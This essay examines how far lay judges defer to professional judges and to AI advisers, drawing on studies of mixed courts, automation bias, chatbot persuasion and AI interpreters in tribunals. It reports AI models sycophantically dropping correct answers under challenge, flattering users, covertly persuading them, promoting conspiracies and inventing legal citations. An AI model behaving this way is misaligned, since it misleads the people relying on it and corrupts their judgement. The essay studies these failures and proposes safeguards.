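The experiment suggests that the presence of citizens alone has little effect on verdicts, but the evidence is limited. The auditors relied mainly on participants' accounts and watched only an hour of one hearing, so they could have missed small changes. Three professional judges may also restrain each other, so citizens would add less restraint than in a German court with a single professional judge.

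Lay assessors made deliberations much longer, and a session with them usually covered 3 cases instead of 8 to 20. A defendant may benefit from this extra attention even if the verdict stays the same, though other defendants may have to wait longer for their trials.

France is still considering the use of citizen assessors. A government bill published by the Sénat in 2026 would put them on the departmental criminal courts, which try serious crimes without a jury.

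### Independent lay judges can be prejudiced

Defenders of deference can reply that a lay judge's own opinion is not always worth hearing. In Gothenburg, verdicts for defendants with Arabic names depended partly on whether a member of an anti-immigration party sat on the panel. Hans and colleagues call community values a "double-edged sword" because they can keep the law in touch with changing norms but can also bring prejudice into the courtroom.

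Rape trials have caused particular concern because critics in several countries argue that jurors acquit on the basis of false beliefs, for example that a woman who did not physically resist must have consented. Some recent research disputes that English juries are biased in this way. There is also no good comparison with professional judges, who may hold some of the same beliefs. Deferring to the professional judge reduces prejudice only if that judge is less prejudiced than the lay judges.

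Deliberation offers some protection against prejudice, because members who have to explain their votes may find it hard to defend prejudiced reasons. But this works only if they say what they think. A lay judge who has learned to keep quiet may still vote on a prejudice that nobody could challenge.

Voting rules can also limit the harm done by prejudiced lay members without requiring them to defer to the judge. In Japan, citizens cannot convict without a professional judge's vote. This protects defendants from citizens who are prejudiced against them, but it does not help victims when the prejudice favours the defendant.

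## How far do people defer to AI advice when they judge?

In many experiments on AI advice, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the advice and then ask again, so they know what each person thought beforehand. They usually also know when the advice is wrong. Studies of mixed courts can rarely show what a lay judge thought before the professional judge spoke, and it is hard to establish whether a presiding judge's opinion is wrong.

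How much people defer depends heavily on the setting. Judges in one American county rejected almost half of a risk score's recommendations for cash bail. Students who were unsure about a science question usually abandoned their answer after about a minute with a chatbot, even when it had been right.

### Measuring the effect of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

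weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a lay judge first thinks a burglar deserves 10 months in prison, an AI recommends 20, and the lay judge settles on 16. The lay judge moved 6 of the 10 months towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight can't be calculated if the advice matches the first answer.

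*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure for choices between fixed answers, such as guilty and not guilty. This measure, the switch fraction, is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's.

Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers. A weight of 0.6 is too low if the advice was correct and too high if it was badly wrong. The more useful experiments therefore report responses to correct and wrong advice separately.

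Following wrong advice is often a sign of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice because they miss signs of the error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The second reason resembles lay judges' deference to rank, which status characteristics theory is meant to explain.

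### Aversion or appreciation?

Researchers used to disagree about whether people trust machines too little or too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues described "algorithm aversion". People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even if it was more accurate than a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and two colleagues described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

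According to *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (Xie, 2026), later work suggests that appreciation is more common when a task seems objective or statistical, and aversion is more common when it seems to need empathy or moral sensitivity. Criminal sentencing has both kinds of features, so neither finding predicts how people would treat an AI's advice on it.

How far people defer also depends on their experience of the system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people relied heavily on a chatbot from the start, and relied on it less only after learning that it had been wrong. This looks like appreciation at first and something closer to aversion later. In one of the four experiments, participants trusted a chatbot 83% of the time and a human adviser 65%. But the human advisers were other participants,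 so we can't infer from this whether people would trust a chatbot more than a judge.

### Judges with risk scores

The best evidence on real judges comes from a randomised trial of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). At a person's first hearing after arrest, the judge decided whether to release them on a signed promise to return or require a cash deposit.

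The score uses a person's age and criminal record, but not race or gender, to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the estimates into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, which in effect randomized whether the judge saw the score. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

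*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, using interim data from the trial.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| Release without payment | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
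| All cases | 30% | 24% |

The difference between the two columns is the effect of seeing the recommendation, which raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have happened without it. If seeing the recommendation never led a judge to decide against it, it changed the decision in about one in five of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

The judges had good reason to resist the recommendations, since following them more closely would have led to more mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched how the person would have behaved after release without bail. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judges more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than the judges' own, largely because they would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

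Conditions in Dane County favoured independence from the score. The judges made such decisions routinely, had information that the score did not use, and received a recommendation rather than an argument. A citizen who hears a few cases a year may not be as independent. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a second randomised trial of the same score, in Utah, which compares judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

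### Judges with a chatbot

Pakistan's judiciary has tested an AI closer to a legal adviser. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

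The judges used the AI mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The specific training increased use about fourfold and shifted it towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. A district with a typical share of trained judges resolved about 6% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

The trial shows that judges with access to an AI will ask it what the law means, and that training can change what they ask. It does not show how often judges accepted a wrong statement of the law. The appeal rate is only a rough guide to this, because the losing party may not notice the error or may lack the money to appeal.

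### When the chatbot is wrong

Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to a chatbot that gives wrong answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

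On the first four questions, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, which the student had been unsure about (average confidence was 21%), the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

Students who had seen the chatbot get everything right adopted its answer 95% of the time, and those who had seen it get half right did so 80% of the time. Even after four wrong answers, students adopted its fifth answer 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that about 40% of all students would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Students in the always-wrong group knew the chatbot was unreliable, rating how often it was incorrect at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead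 them.

Without feedback on the correct answers, people did not learn from the chatbot's record whether to trust it. They adopted the answers of an always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and those of an always-right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. People were harder to persuade when they were confident in their first answer, which may be why these rates are lower than in the first experiment.

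Courts rarely provide this kind of feedback. A lay judge may learn that an appeal succeeded, but seldom finds out whether the defendant committed the crime.

Deferring to argument makes a court more accurate only if lay judges give way to good reasons more readily than to bad ones. The first experiment also bears on whether people do this. The chatbot persuaded 76% of students on the final question when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the researchers had chosen questions that people find difficult, and the students got only 49% right at first, no better than guessing. A lay judge who has listened to a witness for an hour may have a better basis for resisting a bad argument.

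### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Wrong advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise have admitted they did not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI used in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

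The table shows the results of the second study for people who had no money at stake.

| | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence rating | 30 | 76 |

In the other four experiments, people without AI declined 32 to 44% of the questions when no money was at stake, while people with AI declined 1 to 6%. It made little difference whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically.

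In a criminal court, a member who is not sure that the defendant is guilty should vote to acquit. Advice that replaces doubt with unjustified confidence could therefore change a verdict, even if that member had no firm opinion to begin with. But few people care much about getting a film question right, and the participants, unlike members of a court, had no evidence to check the AI against.

### What makes people more careful?

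Financial incentives helped a little. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Those who could ask for advice did so less often, and accuracy with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the accuracy of people without AI. Lay judges have more serious reasons to be careful than these participants had, although they face no penalty for a mistake.

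Expertise may help more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. On easy identification tasks, an estimated 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed wrong advice from an AI. A background in AI made no significant difference. The cadets may have differed from the public in motivation or education as well as in training, so the study does not show which of these protected them. The result is also limited to tasks on which most people could have spotted the mistake themselves.

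Lawyers would be a more relevant group, but there is less evidence about them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across court cases invented by an AI said they checked its answers more often. This fits the finding that people need to see errors before they become cautious, but the survey did not test whether the students could spot them. The same paper tested AI models on Indian law and found that they often gave wrong answers with great confidence where a statute had recently changed. Such errors reached 31.7%, and a lay judge would have little chance of noticing that the rule was outdated.

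Explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases, comparing a simple display with a fuller one that included explanations in ordinary language. With the fuller display, participants followed correct advice 77% of the time rather than 68%, but rejected wrong advice 35% of the time rather than 44%. They trusted the AI more in general and were no better at recognising its errors.

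Participants would still have done better to trust the AI more. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 75% of cases. They were right in at most 62% of cases with the simple display and 67% with the fuller one, and those figures assume that everyone who rejected wrong advice then found the right answer.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see advice might make them more independent. Every participant in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues committed first, and many still changed their minds, so this is not enough on its own to prevent deference. Testing whether it reduces deference at all would require a comparison with people who saw the advice before forming a view.

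### Persuasion by argument

A chatbot may change people's minds because they trust AI or because it argues well. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot was much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, so trust in AI alone does not explain the effect. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were the most resistant.

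The strongest AI models now argue better than human experts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study, published in June 2026, that compared leading AI models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations about policy. The AI moved people's views about 5 percentage points further than the human experts did, and persuaded people to give more real money to charity.

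The effects are much weaker outside such set conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one open conversation moved it by 21.

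The researchers conclude that experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli likewise sees no evidence that AI persuasion has had large effects in the real world. This is less reassuring for courts than for elections. Members of a tribunal have to discuss the case, so an AI that took part would not have to draw them into a debate.

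People do not reliably resist false claims more than true ones, either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Telling the model to use only accurate information protected people better than their own judgement did, because it made the model far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

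### An AI as a member of the group

Few experiments include an AI in a group's discussion, and apparently none have people deliberate on a verdict with an AI that has a voice or a vote. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an AI as an equal member. People and AI agents played a game in which they all described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, every player was paired with a random partner, saw that partner's description and could adjust their own.

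When one in eight members was an AI, the agents tended to adapt to the people, and the group agreed more closely than a purely human one. When a third were AI, agreement fell by 23%, and the people adapted to the agents more than the agents adapted to them. In these groups, the agents supplied about 61% of the words in the shared description but only about 36% of the underlying ideas, close to their share of the group. When three-quarters were AI, the agents supplied all the ideas.

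People at first resisted wording that they thought came from an AI, but adopted it as it became more common. The AI agents had an advantage because they resembled each other from the start and changed less than the people did. A single AI on a panel would have no similar agents to reinforce its wording, unless the other members had consulted similar systems beforehand. The game also had no correct answer, no vote and nothing at stake, so it shows how a group's language can shift but not whether people would abandon a view about guilt.

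Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied pressure from several AI advisers at once. They asked 348 people to make predictions, including whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered first, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. People answered more accurately with a small panel than with a single AI, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused.

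All the AIs on these panels were trained on the same data, so they were likely to share mistakes, but participants could easily have taken their agreement for strong evidence. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people did not significantly conform to a group of robots in one earlier version of a classic conformity experiment, but they did in another.

### Mock juries

Some mock trials replace the jurors with AI, so no human juror can defer to it. In October 2025, three chatbots deliberated at the University of North Carolina and unanimously acquitted a teenager in a mock trial based on a real case. The judge in the real case had found the defendant guilty, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025).

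Two Japanese experiments are more relevant because the participants imagined themselves as lay judges. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked people online to read about a murder and rate on a scale from 1 to 8 whether they preferred prison or a suspended sentence. An experienced judge recommended one sentence and an AI trained on past cases recommended the other. The researchers varied which of them recommended prison.

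Participants did not favour either source of advice, and the facts of the case affected their answers much more. In the first experiment, the average answer was 5.2 when a woman had killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him, and 3.4 when she had killed a husband who beat her. Xie reanalysed the data and found that the effect of who recommended prison was close enough to zero to count as negligible in the first experiment, but the result for the second was inconclusive.

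Participants who treated the judge and the AI equally could have given both recommendations considerable weight or ignored both. The experiments cannot show which, because everyone saw two conflicting recommendations and nobody decided without advice. Watamura and colleagues also excluded about half the participants for failing questions about the story. They cite an earlier Japanese experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, in which people acting as jurors followed sentencing recommendations from both human experts and an AI, but relied more on the human experts for heavier sentences in the most important decisions.

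In both experiments by Watamura and colleagues, participants read a short text alone. They never heard the judge or the AI give reasons, and did not have to defend their choice to either.

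## Would lay members of a tribunal defer to an AI interpreter?

Nobody appears to have studied a tribunal in which citizens sit with an AI that interprets the law, so any answer is an inference from research on lay judges and on AI advice.

Suppose the charter of a housing co-operative forbids its board to raise rents "more than once in a year". The board raised them in December and again in January. An official ruled that the charter allows this because the two increases fell in different calendar years. Two citizens and an AI interpreter must decide whether the ruling is faithful to the charter. Each has one vote, and the majority decides. They may not change the charter or consider whether its rule is a good one.

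The AI reads "a year" as a calendar year, while both citizens had taken it to mean any twelve months. They can outvote the AI if they both keep their reading, as two lay judges (Schöffen) can outvote the professional judge in the usual German court of three.

Whether a ruling fits a text is a question of law. Lay judges probably defer most on such questions, although the evidence, such as Baderschneider's interviews, is thin. This tribunal would also have no witnesses, so its lay members would not get to assess testimony, the task lay judges are best equipped to do.

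The lay members would keep one advantage, because the disputed word, "year", is an everyday one and they know how people use it as well as any lawyer does.

### AI in real tribunals

The closest existing arrangement is in arbitration, where parties let a private decision-maker settle their dispute with a binding decision called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it trained the system on past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

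The service now takes commercial cases too. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI summarises each side's case, the parties correct the summaries, and the AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, which the parties never see, and revises it if necessary before issuing the award.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the AI arbitrator had not yet produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association now advertises early results, such as construction cases that finish 20 to 25% faster, but its description of the service doesn't include the number of awards. It also omits how often arbitrators reject the AI's conclusion, which would be the closest figure to a dissent rate. Travers Smith, another law firm, thought parties would want to know that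 figure.

Even that figure would be only a rough guide to how citizens would behave, because the reviewer is a trained arbitrator with the final say. Trained arbitrators do not always check carefully, though. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award by a sole arbitrator whose AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court accepted that AI may assist an arbitrator, but not that it may drive the decision. Quebec's courts have also issued guidelines restricting judges' use of generative AI, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

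Some judges are open to asking an AI what a text means. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, suggested in two opinions that language models might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. Miller (2025) writes in *Extraordinary Meaning* that reactions ranged from enthusiasm to scepticism. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) is sceptical of handing interpretation to a language model.

### What the AI would share with a presiding judge

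An AI interpreter would have the presiding judge's main advantage, knowledge of the law. It could cite earlier rulings on the word "year" that the lay members had never seen, and they could not easily tell whether those rulings were real, relevant or typical. German lay judges have the same difficulty when a professional tells them what courts usually decide.

The AI would also know the file better than the citizens. They can read a short charter themselves, so the gap may be smaller than in a criminal trial, where Schöffen usually do not see the file. But if the co-operative has decades of rulings, only the AI will have read them all.

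If the AI drafted the decision, it would control the written reasons, as professional judges do in mixed courts. Some German judges have reportedly written bad judgments out of resentment at being outvoted. An AI would have no such resentment, but the lay members would still depend on it to defend a reading it had rejected, and they might not notice if it did so badly.

### What it would lack

An AI interpreter has no office, robe or career, and nobody has to fear offending it and then sharing a courtroom with it again. The authoritarian presiding judge Klausa described, who silenced even the junior professional judges, has no obvious counterpart in an AI interpreter.

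Some of that pressure could come from the court instead. If the court presents the AI as its official interpreter, citizens may feel that disagreeing with the AI means contradicting the court. Staff who choose which citizens to call could also stop calling those who often disagree with the AI. The Chinese court in Xin He's study seems to have stopped calling an assessor who insisted on explanations.

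An AI's lack of personal rank might reduce deference less than one would expect. In the version of status characteristics theory set out earlier, a judge with a higher-status occupation, more education and the required legal skill has an expectation of 0.83. Legal skill alone, which is all the AI would have, gives 0.75. The table uses the same formula and two values of q as before.

| Who disagrees with the lay member | Chance that one lay member holds out | Chance that both hold out, if independent |
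|---|---|---|
| Judge with rank, education and legal skill | 30% to 47% | 9% to 22% |
| AI with legal skill only | 33% to 49% | 11% to 24% |

According to the theory, rank has little further effect once a group believes that one member is much better at the task. But sociologists developed the theory for groups of people, and nobody knows whether citizens would treat an AI as a member of the group.

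The effect of routine on deference is harder to predict. A Schöffe (German lay judge) gets to know a judge's habits, while a citizen might get used to an AI that is usually right and stop checking it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more.

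### An answer to every objection

An AI can answer objections immediately for as long as the lay members raise them, whereas a presiding judge gets tired, has other cases and may concede a small point to finish the discussion. The lay members may run out of arguments before the AI does and conclude that they were wrong. In the chatbot experiments, conversation changed more minds than a bare answer did.

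The quality of the argument may not help the citizens judge whether the AI is right. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked three models the same 500 legal questions several times each, in identical words. Depending on the model, the AI favoured a different party at least once on between 10.6% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which one model had favoured opposite sides of the same dispute, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. These were older models, and current ones may be more consistent. But a citizen who finds the AI's reasoning convincing might have been just as convinced by its reasoning for the opposite conclusion.

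### The same model on every panel

Courts have different presiding judges, but every tribunal in a country could use the same AI model. Suppose 100 tribunals face the same question about the same clause of a standard charter, and the citizens always follow the interpreter. If each tribunal has its own judge, with an independent 10% chance of misreading the clause, about 10 tribunals will get it wrong. If they all use one model with a 10% chance of misreading it, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will get it wrong and a 90% chance that none will.

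The expected number of errors is 10 either way. The judges' errors would produce conflicting decisions, which might prompt someone to investigate, while the model's errors would look like settled law. But tenants with identical charters would at least get identical answers from the model.

Choosing the model would then be an important legal decision. John Rizner, who works on legal AI at the software company Filevine, argues that selecting a model for contract cases amounts to choosing among competing philosophies of contract. He recommends disclosing which models and prompts produced a piece of advice, and checking important advice against several systems. The cross-check could catch many errors due to instability, since most of the instability in the 500-question test was specific to one model. It would help less with the 24 questions on which all three models gave unstable answers, about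 twice as many as chance would predict.

### Whoever writes the question

An AI's reading can also depend on how someone words the question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, the law professors Coan and Surden (2025) asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to write Supreme Court opinions on abortion and affirmative action. They asked each question in four ways, once without naming a method of interpretation and three times with different instructions about method.

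On abortion, both models first answered that all bans before a fetus can survive outside the womb are unconstitutional. When told to follow the constitution's original public meaning, both gave the opposite answer. Both returned to their first answer when the researchers described the same theory at greater length, stressing that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. Asking for the original meaning also reversed the result on affirmative action.

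The two models agreed on all eight prompts, so the wording mattered more than the choice of model. Coan and Surden call the exercise illustrative and do not generalise from it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found that phrasing affected models' answers, at least for everyday words. This larger test asked 15 models about ordinary meaning in 138 scenarios, varying the phrasing but not the content. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one phrasing produced a different answer from the others. Reversing the order of the answer choices or adding a negative could be enough to change the answer.

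Coan and Surden conclude that AI moves the value judgements in interpretation elsewhere, often to the person who writes the prompt, rather than removing them. In the rent dispute, someone has to decide whether to ask the AI what "in a year" literally means or which reading would best serve the purpose of the rule. The second question favours the tenants if the rule was meant to protect them from frequent increases. Citizens who see only the answer would be unknowingly deferring to that person's choice of question.

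### The AI may give way instead

Professional judges usually keep their view when a lay judge objects, but an AI may abandon its own. Coan and Surden had two AI models answer, then gave them standard counterarguments and asked them to reconsider. Both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

Newer studies have found that other models also give way when challenged. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenged three small open models on mathematical and medical questions, and the finished versions abandoned 43% to 68% of their correct answers. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models accepted a counterargument more often when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when they compared both answers side by side. The models were also more likely to yield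 to detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal criticism.

A citizen who says that "a year" surely means twelve months might therefore receive a polished legal argument for that reading and take it as independent confirmation. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models in simulated legal consultations, models similarly adopted the client's version of the dispute without checking it and then built legal support for it. If the two citizens disagree, the AI's vote decides the case and could go to whoever argued last.

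The file could mislead the AI as well. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on how European Union laws affect one another, using reference texts with subtle alterations. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but the models tended to rely on it, and larger models were more vulnerable. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable interpreter will be harder to mislead.

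### More deference, the same or less?

Lay members might defer to an AI more than to a professional judge because it has an answer to every question and they rarely find out when it was wrong. On a tribunal of one AI and two lay members, the AI also needs to persuade only one of them to get a majority.

Lay members might defer to an AI interpreter about as much as they do to a judge if legal knowledge is the main cause of their deference. The calculation from status characteristics theory and Machura's results on respect for authority both suggest this.

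Lay members might defer less to an AI interpreter because disagreeing with a machine is socially easy, and because cases like the one in Quebec give them a reason to check its answers. They may also think that an AI overlooks unfairness. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. A citizen who considers two rent increases in two months unjust may feel free to outvote an interpreter that gives no weight to the tenants' hardship. But a tribunal that only has to decide what the charter means may want such an interpreter.

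Whether lay members would defer to an AI probably depends on the wording of the charter. If it used a technical term such as "force majeure", they would have no reading of their own and probably wouldn't resist the AI more than they would a judge. They would already have a reading of a word like "year", and might find it easier to keep because disagreeing with the AI wouldn't offend anyone.

Deferring would also often be sensible. If the AI read charters correctly 95% of the time and all three members voted independently, the citizens would make the tribunal more accurate than the AI alone only if each was right more than 81% of the time. Nobody has such figures for any real AI interpreter, and some disputed clauses may have no single correct reading.

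### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is for citizens to write down their own interpretation of the text before seeing the AI's. As the chatbot experiments showed, this would not prevent deference, but it would record how often citizens initially disagreed with the AI and how often they then switched to its interpretation.

The AI could also present the best case for each reading instead of recommending one. Coan and Surden tried this with the Third Amendment, which bars the US government from lodging soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked two models whether it would stop the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house uninvited. The models reached opposite conclusions when asked for a decision, because only one took the word "soldier" literally. Both set out several interpretations for a judge to weigh when they were asked for various perspectives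 instead. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest giving the AI both readings at once, without revealing which one the citizens prefer.

Where the law is clear, a model that argues both sides well may make a hopeless reading look reasonable, and the citizens would lose the guidance they most need. One remedy is to ask the AI the question in many wordings and tell the citizens how the answers divide. If 19 out of 20 answers favour the calendar year, the citizens have some reason to take that reading seriously, though those 19 could share an error. If the answers split 11 to 9, the majority answer deserves little weight.

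Letting the citizens deliberate alone after hearing the AI would stop it from answering every objection immediately, though they could still send it a written question. But misunderstandings would take longer to correct, and with only two citizens, one might defer to the more confident or better educated other instead of to the AI. If they disagreed, the AI's vote would still decide the outcome.

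### Testing with planted errors

None of these precautions shows whether citizens would notice a mistake. After the Quebec ruling, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when there are no glaring errors such as invented cases. The organisers of a tribunal could test for it by having the AI give a deliberately wrong reading in some practice cases and counting how often the citizens object.

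They would also have to count objections to sound readings, as this invented example with 200 practice cases shows.

| Invented example | Objected to the 40 planted errors | Objected to the 160 sound readings |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 (75%) | 16 (10%) |
| Group B | 30 (75%) | 120 (75%) |
| Group C | 4 (10%) | 16 (10%) |

Groups A and B catch the same number of errors, but only Group A can tell good readings from bad ones. Group C accepts most readings, while Group B objects to most of them, so a simple count of dissents would make Group B look the most independent.

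The planted errors should resemble mistakes an AI might make. An invented citation is a poor test because anyone who looks it up will find that it does not exist. Molfetta and colleagues used better alterations. They changed the date on which a rule took effect, widened or narrowed an exception, reversed which of two provisions prevails, or added irrelevant material that suggested the wrong approach.

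A single panel would hear too few cases for a reliable score. Even with 40 planted errors, a measured detection rate of 75% could reflect a true rate from about 60% to 86%, so the organisers would have to combine results from many panels. Citizens who know about the test may also be more alert than usual, which would inflate the score, although the alertness would be welcome if it carried over to real cases. Planting errors in real cases would be riskier, because someone would have to reveal each one before the decision took effect.

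The same method can test the AI. An organiser playing a citizen could raise a mistaken objection to a correct reading and see whether the AI abandons that reading. If it often does, the fact that citizens got the AI to change its reading would be weak evidence that they were right.
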